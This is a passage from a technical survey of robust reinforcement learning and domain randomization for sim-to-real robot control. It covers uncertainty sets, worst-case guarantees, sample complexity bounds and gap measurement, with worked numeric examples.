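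To keep the problem manageable, Gu and colleagues assume that every transition distribution is a mixture of d basic distributions, with known weights that depend on the state and action. The adversary changes the basic distributions, each within its own limit, so a change in one affects every state and action that uses it. Such a set, which they call d-rectangular, links errors in different states more closely than an (s,a)-rectangular set can, and the planner solves only d inner problems at each time step. They prove that the algorithm's average suboptimality shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training episodes. However, the proof needs the mixture structure, and there is no obvious reason to expect that structure in the contact forces on a walking robot.

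### The guarantee

Let π_R be the robust policy and V_R(s) its worst-case value over U, and write V*(π_R) for its expected return from s in the true environment. If P* lies in U, then

V*(π_R) ≥ V_R(s)

for every starting state s. The proof is immediate, because V_R(s) is the minimum over a set of kernels that includes P*. The same reasoning gives a floor for any policy whose worst case over U someone has calculated. What distinguishes the robust policy is that its floor is the highest. The promise concerns the average over many runs, so a single run can earn less, and with a learned Q-function the computed number may itself be too high.

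The inequality does not guarantee that the robust policy beats the ordinary one in reality, and in the two-path problem with a slip probability of 0.2 it does not. Bounding the shortfall, the gap between the robust policy's real return and the best achievable one, requires a ceiling on the best real return as well as the floor. If P* lies in U, the optimistic value is such a ceiling. Iyengar defines it as the highest return that any policy can achieve under any kernel in U, and it is no harder to compute than the robust value. The shortfall is then at most the optimistic value minus V_R(s). In the two-path problem with ρ = 0.3, the optimistic value is 10, for a short path without slips, and the floor is 7.3, so the robust policy can fall short of the best by at most 2.7.

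The penalised version gives a floor without requiring P* to lie in any particular set. The adversary could have picked P* and paid for it, so the real return is at least the penalised value minus what P* would have cost. If the distance between P0 and P* is at most e at every state and action, that cost is at most

γσe/(1−γ).

This is the simulation lemma's bound with σ replacing one factor of 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, e = 0.001 and σ = 10, the deduction is 0.99, compared with 9.9 in the simulation lemma. However, it is subtracted from the penalised value, which is lower than the simulated return whenever the adversary can find a departure that reduces the return by more than its penalty.

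## What a worst-case guarantee covers and what it leaves out

A robust policy's guaranteed return holds only if the true kernel P* lies in the uncertainty set, and the planning algorithm cannot check that. In the earlier two-path problem, the short path has a return of 10, or 0 after a slip, and the long path has a return of 8, or 6 after a slip. A designer who picks a radius of 0.1 allows slip probabilities up to 0.15. The robust policy then takes the short path, with a guaranteed average return of 8.5. If the real slip probability is 0.35, P* lies outside the set and the robot's average return is 6.5, compared with 7.3 on the long path.

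With a radius of 0.3, the set includes that kernel, and the policy takes the long path. If the real slip probability is only 0.15, the robot earns 7.7 on that path, which meets the guarantee of at least 7.3 but is 0.8 less than the 8.5 it could have earned on the short one.

The smaller set lacked coverage and the larger one was conservative. Each mistake happens to lower the average return by 0.8 here. Lack of coverage also misleads the designer, who believes that the average return is at least 8.5 when it is 6.5, and may have judged the robot fit for use on that basis.

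Coverage does not fail all at once. Suppose the distance between P0 and P* is at most ρ + δ at every state and action, so that P* may lie outside a total variation set of radius ρ by as much as δ. Start at P0 and go the fraction ρ/(ρ+δ) of the way to P*. The kernel at that point is in the set and within δ of P*. The simulation lemma applies between the two, so the real return is at least

V_R − γδ/(1−γ)².

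For a single decision like the choice of path, the loss is at most δ times the range of outcomes. On the short path that is 0.2 × 10 = 2, exactly the drop from 8.5 to 6.5. In long tasks, a small δ can allow a much larger loss. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, even Lobel and Parr's tighter bound allows a loss of 49.75 out of 100.

### Errors the set cannot contain

A large radius does not help if the set has the wrong shape. A Kullback-Leibler set cannot add outcomes that the simulator never produces, and a physics simulator without added noise sends each state and action to one next state. A Kullback-Leibler set of any radius around such a simulator therefore contains only the simulator itself, so robust training reduces to ordinary training.

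Total variation and Wasserstein sets do contain other kernels, but different ones. Suppose the simulator always puts a foot down at 10.0 centimetres, and consider two ways in which reality might differ:

| Real behaviour | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foot always lands at 10.1 cm | 1 | infinite | 0.1 cm |
| The foot lands at 10.0 cm, but slides 20 cm further in one step out of 100 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.2 cm |

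A total variation set of radius 0.01 covers the rare slide but not the constant error of a millimetre. Covering that error requires a radius of 1, and a set of that radius contains every kernel. A Wasserstein set of radius 0.2 centimetres covers both the slide and the constant error, but it also contains many other kernels, including one with a slide of two metres in every thousandth step.

Adding noise to the simulator makes the Kullback-Leibler divergences finite, but the rare slide's is far larger than the constant shift's. With random landing errors that have a standard deviation of one millimetre, as before, the constant shift has a divergence of only 0.5. The rare slide has one of about 200, because it takes the foot 200 standard deviations away from where the simulator puts it. To cover the slide, a designer would need a radius so large that the set also contained constant shifts of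 two centimetres.

The same problem arises when engineers estimate the simulator's kernel from samples. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDP* (2020) points out that a Kullback-Leibler ball around a discrete distribution contains no relevant continuous distributions, whereas a Wasserstein ball contains both kinds. However, according to *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (2022), a Kullback-Leibler set can be the better choice when one is confident about which outcomes are possible, because it includes only distributions over those outcomes.

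The planner also needs to know the value of a missing outcome, so adding that outcome to the set is not enough on its own. Li, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model*, constructed a two-step problem in which the simulator never reaches one of the four final states. Once the transition probabilities can change by more than 0.02, the robust choice switches to the action that looks worse in simulation, and finding it requires knowing the value of the unreachable state. Each learning method had 20,000 interactions with the simulator. Two robust methods that learned by running episodes never reached that state and did badly under large perturbations. The method that could place the simulator in any state found the robust policy every time.

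### One surface with many frictions

In the earlier example with two ramps, a rectangular set gave a worst case of 2 for a trip that earns 6 on any single surface. If there is also a flat route that always earns 4, a planner with a rectangular set takes it because 4 is more than 2. This choice gives up 2 units of return whether the floor is slippery or rough, and it protects only against a floor that is rough going down and slippery going up.

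The remedy is to drop rectangularity and let the set contain only kernels with a single friction, but Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that this makes the problem NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows reasonably with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For example, suppose the environment has many unknown properties, each either true or false everywhere. An episode starts in a randomly chosen state. Each state has a list of three conditions on the properties, and the robot fails there if at least one of them holds. To make the robot fail in every state, the adversary must find values for the properties that meet at least one condition on every list. This is the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem, and it arises even when the policy is fixed and the only task is to find its worst case.

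Researchers usually assume rectangularity for computational reasons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) give this reason when they adopt it in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*. A non-rectangular problem can still be easy, though. For example, if friction is the only unknown and takes one of five values, one can evaluate a given policy under all five.

The adversary's freedom to pick a new distribution at every step extends the guarantee to some errors that no single kernel describes. Suppose a robot's state omits its battery charge, but the distribution of the next state lies in U(s,a) at every charge level. Total variation and Kullback-Leibler sets are convex, so mixtures of these distributions also lie in U(s,a). The adversary could therefore reproduce the result of any battery behavior during the run. Against a policy that looks only at the current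 state, this adversary can do no more harm than the worst fixed kernel. The guaranteed return therefore holds for this robot, even though its dynamics have no single true kernel P* over positions and velocities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an introduction to the field with the same title as the paper by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, contains the related result that, for s-rectangular sets, drawing new transition probabilities in every period leads to the same problem as keeping them fixed.

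Robust policies are also conservative because a robust MDP ignores how probable the different kernels in the set are, according to *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020), which follows earlier work on this point. This cause is unrelated to rectangularity. In the two-path problem, a radius of 0.3 allows slip probabilities from 0 to 0.35. If the designer thinks all of these equally likely, the average slip probability is 0.175, and the expected returns are 8.25 for the short path and 7.65 for the long one. The long path is still optimal under the worst-case criterion.

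### Choosing the radius

In most of this theory, the radius is given. Panaganti and Kalathil say it may be available as a design parameter, and they suggest tuning it like any other setting of a learning algorithm. They tried this on Frozen Lake, a small grid world where an agent must cross ice without falling into the water. They computed a robust policy for each of 16 radii from 0.1 to 1.6 and tested the policies over 1,000 games, in environments that replaced the agent's action with a random one at rates from 0.1 to 0.5. The policy computed with a radius of 1.2 won most often.

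The best radius of 1.2 is odd, because total variation distance as Panaganti and Kalathil define it never exceeds 1. Every radius from 1 upwards gives the same set, containing all kernels, so 1.2 should do no better than 1.1 or 1.6. Perhaps the code leaves out the factor of ½ in the definition, in which case the best radius was 0.6 under their definition.

The larger problem with tuning is that it requires trials in the target environment, or in one known to resemble it. Someone who can run a thousand trials on the real robot has less need of a worst-case guarantee. The radius that performs best in these trials also may not cover P*, since a policy can do well in the tested environments even if its computed worst case is not a true lower limit. A radius chosen this way may be a good engineering decision, but tuning does not establish that it covers P*, which the guarantee requires.

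### What the sample bounds count

Much of the recent theory concerns how many samples are needed to learn a robust policy. The standard setting assumes a generative model, a simulator that the learner can start in any state with any action. The learner draws N next states for each of the S × A state-action pairs, estimates P0 from the frequencies, and runs robust value iteration on the estimate. The sample complexity is the total number of draws needed to make the policy ε-optimal, meaning that its worst-case value is within ε of the best possible worst-case value.

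Panaganti and Kalathil proved bounds for three kinds of set. For total variation, theirs was larger than the bound for ordinary reinforcement learning by factors of S and 1/(1−γ), and they could not tell whether the problem or their proof was to blame. It was the proof. Shi and colleagues found upper and lower bounds that match, apart from logarithmic factors, and are never larger than the ordinary one. They also studied the chi-square divergence,

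Σ [p(s′) − q(s′)]² / q(s′),

where q is the simulator's distribution. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the results compare like this:

| Uncertainty set | Samples needed | Relative to ordinary learning when γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | SA / [(1−γ)³ε²] | 1 |
| Total variation, radius ρ above 1−γ (Shi and colleagues) | SA / [(1−γ)²ρε²] | 1/30 for ρ = 0.3 |
| Chi-square, radius about 1 (Shi and colleagues) | SA / [(1−γ)⁴ε²] | 100 |
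| Kullback-Leibler, radius ρ (Panaganti and Kalathil, upper bound only) | S²A exp(1/(1−γ)) / [ρ²(1−γ)⁴ε²] | above 10⁴⁵ |

It seems strange that a robust policy could be cheaper to learn than an ordinary one. The explanation lies in how a total variation adversary compresses the value function. Let V_max and V_min be the highest and lowest robust values of any state. From any state, the adversary can send at least a share ρ of the probability to the worst state, so

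V_max ≤ 1 + γ[(1−ρ)V_max + ρV_min].

Rewards are never negative, so V_min is at least γV_min. Subtracting gives

V_max − V_min ≤ 1 / [1 − γ(1−ρ)].

With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.3, the values of all states lie within 3.3 of each other, whereas in the ordinary problem they can differ by up to 100. Errors in the estimated kernel therefore have little effect on the values, and fewer samples suffice. But this happens because the robust objective gives less weight to later rewards, which also makes large total variation sets less useful.

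Chi-square sets require many samples because they can magnify rare events. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the simulator can have a probability of about 1 in 100 under a kernel at chi-square distance 1. The learner therefore has to estimate rare probabilities accurately, and it needs about 10,000 draws to see such an outcome once. Kullback-Leibler sets magnify rare events further. With a radius of 0.6, the same outcome can have a probability of 1 in 10. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) accordingly includes the smallest non-zero probability in the simulator's kernel in its analysis. The very large figure in the table is an upper bound, so the true requirement may be far lower.

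*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, treats the total variation case as settled and the others as much less clear. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, have since settled it for tasks without discounting, where the aim is the highest average reward per step. Their bounds depend on the bias span H, which measures how much the starting state affects the total reward collected before the system settles into its long-run behaviour. They write H₀ for the simulator's span and H_ρ for the robust one. Up to logarithms, the required number of samples is

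(SA/ε²) × min(H₀, H_ρ) if ε is larger than about ρH₀,

(SA/ε²) × [min(H₀, H_ρ) + ρH_ρ²] if it is smaller.

The best robust average reward is at most ρH₀ below the best ordinary one, and this bound sets the dividing line. With ρ = 0.001 and H₀ = 10, the gap is at most 0.01 per step, so a designer who tolerates a larger error only needs to solve the ordinary problem. The result assumes that under every policy and every kernel in the set, the system ends up in the same group of recurring states wherever it starts. A robot that never falls in simulation but could not get up if it did violates this assumption, because its starting position determines whether it stays upright or on the floor forever.

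All samples in these results come from P0. The error ε compares two worst-case values over the same set, and neither involves the real environment. Li and colleagues, who are unusually explicit about this, assume a known rule that assigns a set of kernels to each simulator, and assume that the real kernel lies in the set assigned to theirs. Their bound includes a factor for how sensitive the set is to changes in the estimate of P0, but no term for the possibility that the rule is wrong.

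### Measuring the gap with real data

In the two-path problem, one can easily measure the radius instead of guessing it. If the robot takes the short path 100 times and slips 15 times, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the slip probability runs from about 0.09 to 0.24. A radius of 0.19 covers the whole interval, and the short path is still the robust choice. But this takes 100 real trials for one action in one state, and a walking robot has a continuum of states and actions, so one cannot repeat the trials for every combination.

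Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell (2021), in *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization*, try to generalise from a small amount of real data. They train neural networks to estimate the transition ratio

ζ(s′|s,a) = P*(s′|s,a) / P0(s′|s,a),

which is above 1 for transitions that are more common in reality than in the simulator. To predict the real return of a policy, they run it in the simulator and multiply each reward by the ratios of all the transitions that led to it. The ratio would also give the radius, since the total variation distance is half the average of |ζ − 1| under P0, provided that the simulator can produce every real outcome.

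Most of their tests compare one simulator with another. They change the chance that a move in a grid world goes wrong, the gravity acting on a cart with a pole, or the length of a simulated arm's links. One test uses hardware, a Kinova robot arm that moves to five goals under a simple hand-written controller. The arm's real average return was −0.911. The simulator predicted −1.181, and the corrected estimate was −1.095, so the correction removed about a third of the error. Because the simulator underestimated the return, this test measures whether the correction improves prediction, not whether it protects against failure.

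The method has two weaknesses that matter for guarantees. First, errors in the ratios multiply along the run. If each ratio is 1 per cent too high, their product after 100 steps is 2.7 times its correct value. The bound that Katdare and colleagues prove grows exponentially with the length of the task. Second, the ratio is undefined for an outcome that the simulator never produces. If a robot falls with probability 0.01 in reality but never in simulation, the formula gives a distance of 0.005 instead of 0.01, and the predicted return omits any damage from the fall.

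Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the gap on real machines throughout. They deliberately used a crude model, a point with a heading that moves forward and turns. They compared it with a four-legged robot and with small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely. In each trial they sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and recorded how far its next position and heading were from the model's prediction. They took the largest error in N trials as the measured gap.

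Suppose a random trial's error exceeds c with probability ε. The largest of N errors is below c only if all N are, which happens with probability at most (1−ε)^N. For N = 600 and ε = 0.005, this is just under 0.05, so the guarantee for the wheeled robots is that, with 95 per cent confidence, a new trial stays within the measured gap at least 99.5 per cent of the time. For the four-legged robot, 100 trials give 97 per cent at the same confidence.

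They then added to the model random disturbances up to the size of the gap, and looked for controllers that reached a goal without a collision in at least 99 per cent of simulated scenarios. On hardware, the chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 randomised tests with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged one. This is evidence that the controllers transfer to hardware, though the four-legged robot's results are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

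The certificate is weaker than it looks because it covers only single steps. If 0.5 per cent of steps may exceed the gap, and they do so independently, the chance of at least one such step in a run of 200 is 63 per cent. The certificate also applies only to positions and commands drawn the way the trials drew them, and a good controller will choose others. The bound is also loose. For the wheeled robots, the gap was 0.198 in a measure that combines metres and radians, almost twice the largest change the model can make in one step. Akella and colleagues note that a bound that is too large makes the controller too conservative, while one that is too small can make it unsafe.

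A single bound on the model's error has to be as large as the worst error anywhere. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) replace it with a function of the state and the command, so that the bound can be tight where the model is good. They fit the function to a grid of sampled states and extend it to the states in between by assuming that the errors change smoothly. Their earlier method assumed a simulator without randomness. When they ran the controller from that method 1,000 times from the same starting point in a simulator with noise, 44 runs ended in a collision. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, with a certificate of 95.95 per cent.

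That certificate covers the expected trajectory, the average over many runs. The experiments had no collisions, but the theorem does not guarantee this, because an average path can pass an obstacle at a safe distance while some individual runs hit it. Despite the paper's title, Sangeerth and colleagues did not use a physical robot. They compared a three-line mathematical model of a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with the simulator Gazebo, and a textbook pendulum model with the simulator PyBullet. The certificate therefore covers the gap between the simple model and the better simulator, on the assumption that the better simulator is close to reality. They leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work.

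## Domain randomization: training for the average over many simulators

Domain randomization judges a policy by its average return over many simulators, whereas a robust MDP judges it by the lowest. The designer chooses a probability distribution ν over the simulator's physical parameters ξ. Each training episode starts with a new draw of ξ, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The policy acts in that simulator, and the learning algorithm updates it using the rewards it collected. Over many episodes this approximates the solution of

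max over π of E[V_ξ(π)],

where V_ξ(π) is the expected return of π in the simulator with parameters ξ, and the average is over ξ drawn from ν.

The procedure doesn't have to search for a worst kernel, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and with continuous states. It also avoids one kind of pessimism, because ξ stays fixed for the episode and the policy never has to prepare for the impossible mixtures of floors that a rectangular set contains.

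Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, credit the method to a 2017 paper by Tobin and colleagues, though Vidyasagar had proposed a similar average criterion for designing controllers in 2001. According to Chen and colleagues, engineers first calibrate the simulator to the real system as well as they can, then randomize around the result, hoping the range covers the remaining error.

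### The average and the worst case can disagree

In the two-path problem, the short path gives a higher reward but a larger loss after a slip. Suppose the designer thinks the slip probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.35, so its average is 0.2.

| Criterion | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the range | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Worst case (slip probability 0.35) | 6.5 | 7.3 |

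Domain randomization takes the short path and robust planning takes the long one, but only the robust figure is a floor.

The result now depends on the designer's choice of distribution, as it depended on the radius before. The preferred path again switches at a slip probability of 0.25, so domain randomization would also choose the long path if the distribution's mean were above that value. Only the mean matters here because the robot makes a single decision. Training on a single simulator with a slip probability of 0.2 would have led to the same policy, so randomizing gained nothing. Randomization has more to offer when the same hidden parameter affects many steps, because the policy can then learn about it during the episode.

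### Why memory matters

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips in one episode, always on the same floor. The slip probability is 0.05 on a good floor and 0.35 on a bad one, and training draws each floor with probability ½. A policy without memory does best on average by always taking the short path. On the bad floor, it loses 0.8 per trip compared with the long path, or 800 over the episode.

A policy with memory can take the short path 20 times, count the slips, and switch permanently to the long path if there were at least four. On the bad floor, the test adds 20 × 0.8 = 16 to the expected loss. With probability 0.044, the robot slips fewer than four times and stays on the short path for the other 980 trips, which adds about 35 more, for a total of 51 instead of 800. On the good floor, the robot switches by mistake with probability 0.016, for an expected loss of about 25. A longer test makes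 both mistakes rarer, and its length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of trips to keep the expected loss from them small.

Chen and colleagues describe this situation as a latent Markov decision process. At the start of each episode, one Markov decision process is drawn at random from a set, and the policy interacts with it for H steps without being told which one it is. The best action generally depends on the whole history, because past transitions provide evidence about which process was drawn. Engineers therefore often give the policy a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, as OpenAI did for its robot hand in 2018.

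If a policy that tests the floor earns more on average, training should favour it, so nobody has to program the test. Maximizing the average return also limits the shortfall on each floor. The counting policy has an average shortfall of (51 + 25)/2 = 38 over the two floors, so the policy with the highest average return has an average shortfall of at most 38. Since a shortfall is never negative, that policy's shortfall on either floor is at most 76.

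Chen and colleagues use the same argument for M equally likely simulators. If some policy has a shortfall of at most C in each simulator, the policy with the best average performance has a shortfall of at most MC in each. So if they can construct one good policy by hand, they can bound the shortfall of domain randomization without knowing how its policy behaves.

The factor M also applies to errors in training. The theorems concern the exact optimum of the average, which no real training run finds. If training ends with an average return 1 below the optimum, the entire loss may fall on a single simulator, lowering the return there by M.

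### Bounds on the shortfall

The results require two assumptions. The first is that the real environment is one of the simulators in the family, much as P* had to lie in the uncertainty set. The second is that in each simulator, some policy can get from any given state to any other in at most D expected steps, where D is called the diameter. A robot that can fall and cannot get up violates the second assumption.

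The second assumption is needed because learning from experience requires mistakes to be reversible. Chen and colleagues give an example with M doors, each leading to a room that the robot can never leave. In simulator i, the room behind door i gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other rooms give none. The robot cannot identify the simulator before it chooses. If it chooses at random, it picks a wrong door with probability 1 − 1/M and gets no reward for the rest of the episode. The shortfall therefore grows in proportion to H, the worst possible rate.

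The results below are for a finite family under both assumptions, and they omit constants. S is the number of states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Family of M simulators | Shortfall over H steps | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Any two differ by at least δ somewhere | D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ | Upper bound |
| No condition on differences | D √(M³ H log(MH)) | Upper bound |
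| A specially constructed family | √(DMH) | Lower bound for every policy |

The first row requires that for any two simulators there is at least one state and action where the summed absolute difference between their next-state distributions is δ or more. The hand-made policy behind the bound eliminates candidate simulators one at a time. It takes two remaining candidates, finds the state and action where they differ most, and goes there repeatedly to collect samples. Since the actual simulator is still unknown, it tries each candidate's fastest route in turn, for 2D steps each. The actual simulator's route reaches the chosen state within those 2D steps with probability at least ½. After enough samples, the policy discards the less likely of the two candidates. After at most M − 1 rounds, only one candidate is left, and the policy acts optimally for that simulator for the rest of the episode.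 Each sample takes on the order of MD steps and there are up to M − 1 rounds, which gives DM². The averaging argument adds the third factor of M.

The bound contains three logarithms of H. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* reduces these to one by choosing the number of samples more carefully, which replaces log²(SMH/δ) with log²(S/δ²).

Without separation, two candidate simulators can be so alike that telling them apart would take too long. The constructed policy then acts optimistically. It treats the candidate with the highest achievable average reward as the true one, follows the optimal policy for that candidate, and drops it only when its predictions are off by more than chance would explain. If a wrong candidate keeps predicting well, the robot earns about the reward it expected and has no reason to switch. The total shortfall grows roughly as √H, so the shortfall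 per step shrinks roughly as 1/√H.

The lower bound proves that, in general, no policy can improve on √H. Suppose the wrong choice loses ε per step. Detecting this difference takes around 1/ε² steps, by which time the policy has lost about 1/ε. If ε is 1/√H, detection takes the whole episode and the loss is about √H. The loss is smaller for other values of ε, because a larger difference takes fewer steps to detect and a smaller one loses less per step. But the upper and lower bounds match only in their dependence on H. With M = 100 and D = 40, they still differ by a factor of about 630.

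Chen and colleagues conclude that transfer can succeed without any real training data. This is right for very long episodes, but the bounds give little information about episodes of ordinary length. If there are ten simulators, the diameter is ten steps, and the omitted constant is 1, the √H bound stays above H, the largest possible loss, until H reaches about 1.7 million. At 50 commands a second, that is more than nine hours of continuous operation. The bound for separated simulators starts even higher, since δ = 0.1 makes the factor 1/δ⁴ equal to 10,000. The actual shortfall may be far smaller, but these theorems do not prove that.

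### Continuous ranges and neglected simulators

Engineers usually draw friction or damping from a continuous interval, so the family is infinite and the chance of drawing exactly the real system is zero. The averaging argument then has to use a neighbourhood of the real system. Let ν(ε) be the probability that a random simulator lies within distance ε of reality. Chen and colleagues assume that the policy's return changes by at most L times the distance between simulators in this neighbourhood, and prove an upper bound of the form

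D √(d H log(…)) / ν(ε) + Lε.

Here d is the eluder dimension, a measure of how many observations a learner may need before the rest become predictable. The logarithm contains H and a second measure of the family's size.

The bound divides by ν(ε) for the same reason it includes the factor M. If simulators near the real one make up a thousandth of the distribution, a policy can do very badly in all of them while its average hardly changes. ν(ε) shrinks quickly as the number of uncertain parameters grows. If "near" means within a band that covers a tenth of each parameter's range, ν(ε) is 0.1 with one parameter and 0.00001 with five independent ones. Doubling all five ranges reduces it by another factor of 32. Wider ranges make the family more likely to contain the real system, but they weaken the guarantee for that system. The formula is only an upper bound, so the true shortfall may not grow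 at anything like this rate.

One of their examples, however, shows that the danger is real. Suppose there are two actions and an episode of H = 1,000 steps. The first action always gives a reward of ½. The second gives less than ¼ in 4,004 simulators and 1 in the remaining one. Trying the second action once would reveal whether the robot is in the exceptional simulator, but it sacrifices about ¼ of reward on average, while the expected gain is at most 500/4,005, or about ⅛. The policy with the best average reward therefore never tries it. If the real system is the exceptional one, the robot loses ½ at every step, 500 in total, even though its policy has perfect memory and the real system matches one of the simulators.

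Robust planning that maximises the worst-case return makes the same choice, since the first action guarantees 500 and trying the second can only lower that guarantee. A designer who minimised the largest shortfall, or regret, would try the second action once, at a loss of less than ½. Robustness can therefore mean maximising the lowest return or minimising the largest regret, and the two can require different behaviour.

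The remaining assumption, that the real system belongs to the family, is the hardest to believe. The appendix to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* has a version of the simulation lemma for this case. If two kernels are at most Δ apart in total variation at every state and action, the return of any policy over H steps differs by at most H²Δ between them. If the closest simulator in the family is within Δ of reality in this sense, the bound on the shortfall rises by up to 2H²Δ, twice the difference in return, as with the original lemma. With H = 1,000 and Δ = 0.0001, the increase is 200 when the maximum return is 1,000. This term grows much faster than √H, so even a small fixed error shared by all the simulators removes the favourable rate for long episodes.

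### Fitting the distribution to real data

If ν(ε) is the weak point, an obvious remedy is to move the distribution towards the real system. Offline domain randomization does this with recorded data, before training and without further trials on hardware. The data are N real transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* studies a version in which the distribution is Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the designer picks the μ and Σ that maximise the likelihood

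∏ E[P_ξ(s′|s,a)],

where the product is over the recorded transitions and the expectation over ξ drawn from the Gaussian. Training then proceeds as usual with the fitted distribution.

Other methods use the data differently. DROID fits the simulator to a single human demonstration by reducing the distance between the real and simulated motions. BayesSim trains a network to predict a posterior distribution, which represents how plausible each ξ is given the data. DROPO, the method the theory most closely follows, fits a Gaussian by likelihood. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* reports that DROPO transfers better on standard benchmarks than DROID, BayesSim or hand-chosen uniform ranges.

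The main theorem is that the fit is consistent, meaning that as N grows, the fitted mean converges to the true parameters ξ* and the covariance to zero. This is because, for large N, the log-likelihood divided by N approaches a constant minus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real next-state distribution and the one the fitted mixture predicts. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions agree, so the best fit reproduces the real transitions exactly.

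Fitting a distribution over parameters to recorded states and actions identifies ξ* only if no other distribution reproduces them, a condition known as identifiability. Recordings of a block sliding to a stop on a level floor don't meet this condition. They show the friction coefficient but not the mass, which has no effect on how quickly the block slows down. A robot that later has to lift the block needs to know its mass. In such cases, the estimate converges to the set of all distributions that fit the recordings equally well, and the theory does not limit the size of that set.

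The other, more technical assumptions are that the parameters lie in a bounded region, that transition probabilities vary continuously with ξ, and that no recorded transition is nearly impossible under any candidate distribution. The last assumption rules out ordinary Gaussian noise, but convergence in probability needs only a weaker one that limits how often very improbable transitions occur. Almost sure convergence also requires the log-likelihood to change at a limited rate as μ and Σ change. Contacts need not violate this requirement, because a small change in friction usually changes the transition probabilities only slightly, even though a small change in the robot's position can change the next state abruptly when its foot is about to touch the ground.

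When the theorem applies, the fitted distribution eventually puts nearly all its probability close to ξ*, so ν(ε) approaches 1 and the penalty for neglected simulators disappears. But consistency alone doesn't establish how many transitions this takes.

The fitted spread can also mislead when the dataset is small, because it does not measure the designer's remaining uncertainty about the parameters. The likelihood averages over ξ separately for each transition, as if the real system drew new parameters every time. Suppose a robot pushes a block ten times, and the simulator predicts a sliding distance of ξ centimetres plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The mixture then predicts a variance of 1 + Σ. The best-fitting Σ is the mean squared deviation of the ten distances from their average, minus 1, or zero if that is negative. If the real block has one fixed ξ, the fitted Σ is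 zero about 65 per cent of the time. The designer would then train on a single simulator, even though the average distance, which is the estimate of ξ, still has a standard error of 0.3 centimetres.

The spread stays positive if the parameters vary between transitions, or if no single ξ fits the data because the simulator is wrong in some other way. In the second case, the estimate converges to the distribution that best fits the recorded transitions, but that distribution may fit poorly in the states a new policy will visit.

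### Three ways to use an uncertain model

Control theory offers a simpler setting in which to ask how wide the distribution should be and whether averaging really beats the alternatives. In the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus noise:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

The aim is to choose K so that the controller u = Kx minimises the long-run average of a per-step cost that is quadratic in x and u. If the matrices A and B are known, computers can routinely solve an equation for the best K.

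Control engineers learned early that a controller optimized for one model can be fragile. In the 1970s, they commonly combined an optimal controller with an optimal estimator of the states that sensors do not measure directly. John Doyle showed in 1978 that this combination has no guaranteed stability margin, so a tiny error in the modeled actuator strength can make some systems unstable. Results like this motivated robust control, which designs controllers for a whole set of models and is the forerunner of robust methods in reinforcement learning.

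Fujinami and colleagues assume that A and B are unknown and that the designer has run N experiments with random inputs. Least squares gives an estimate of all the entries, together with an ellipsoid that contains the true values with high probability. They compare three designs:

- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as the truth and computes the best controller for it.
- Robust control minimises the largest excess cost over all systems in the ellipsoid. Excess cost is the shortfall expressed as a cost, so this is the regret version of robustness, which they chose because it simplifies the analysis.
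- Domain randomization minimises the average cost over a uniform distribution on the ellipsoid.

In their one-dimensional example, the first design can fail to stabilize the true system. That system has A = 1.05 and B = 1, so without control the state grows by 5 per cent per step. The cost is x² + 1000u², which discourages strong inputs. If the estimate of A is 1.01, certainty equivalence gives K = −0.0424. With this gain, the state of the estimated system is multiplied by 0.968 at each step and shrinks, but the state of the true system is multiplied by 1.0076, so it grows and the long-run cost is infinite.

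Suppose a designer randomizes A uniformly between 0.95 and 1.07. A controller's average cost is infinite if it fails to stabilise a part of that range that has positive probability. K must therefore be −0.07 or lower, which also stabilises the true system. Averaging enforces stability here only because instability has infinite cost. If a simulated robot just stops earning reward when it falls, its loss is bounded, so a policy that falls in a few simulators can still have a better average if it performs better in the rest.

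### How much data each design needs

The comparison has two parts, the rate at which the excess cost falls once there is plenty of data, and the burn-in, which is the number of experiments needed before the bound applies. Let F be the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much one experiment reveals about each unknown entry. Let Γ be a matrix that measures how strongly errors in the entries raise the cost, and let m be the number of entries. For the burn-in, κ measures how costly the system is to control even with perfect knowledge, and b is the larger of 1 and the size of B. Up to constants, and without the factors that all three share, the results are:

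| Design | Excess cost with plenty of data | Burn-in |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(ΓF⁻¹)/N | κ¹⁰ |
| Robust control | m‖ΓF⁻¹‖/N | the larger of κ⁴ and 1/r² |
| Domain randomization | tr(ΓF⁻¹)/N | κ¹¹b¹⁶ |

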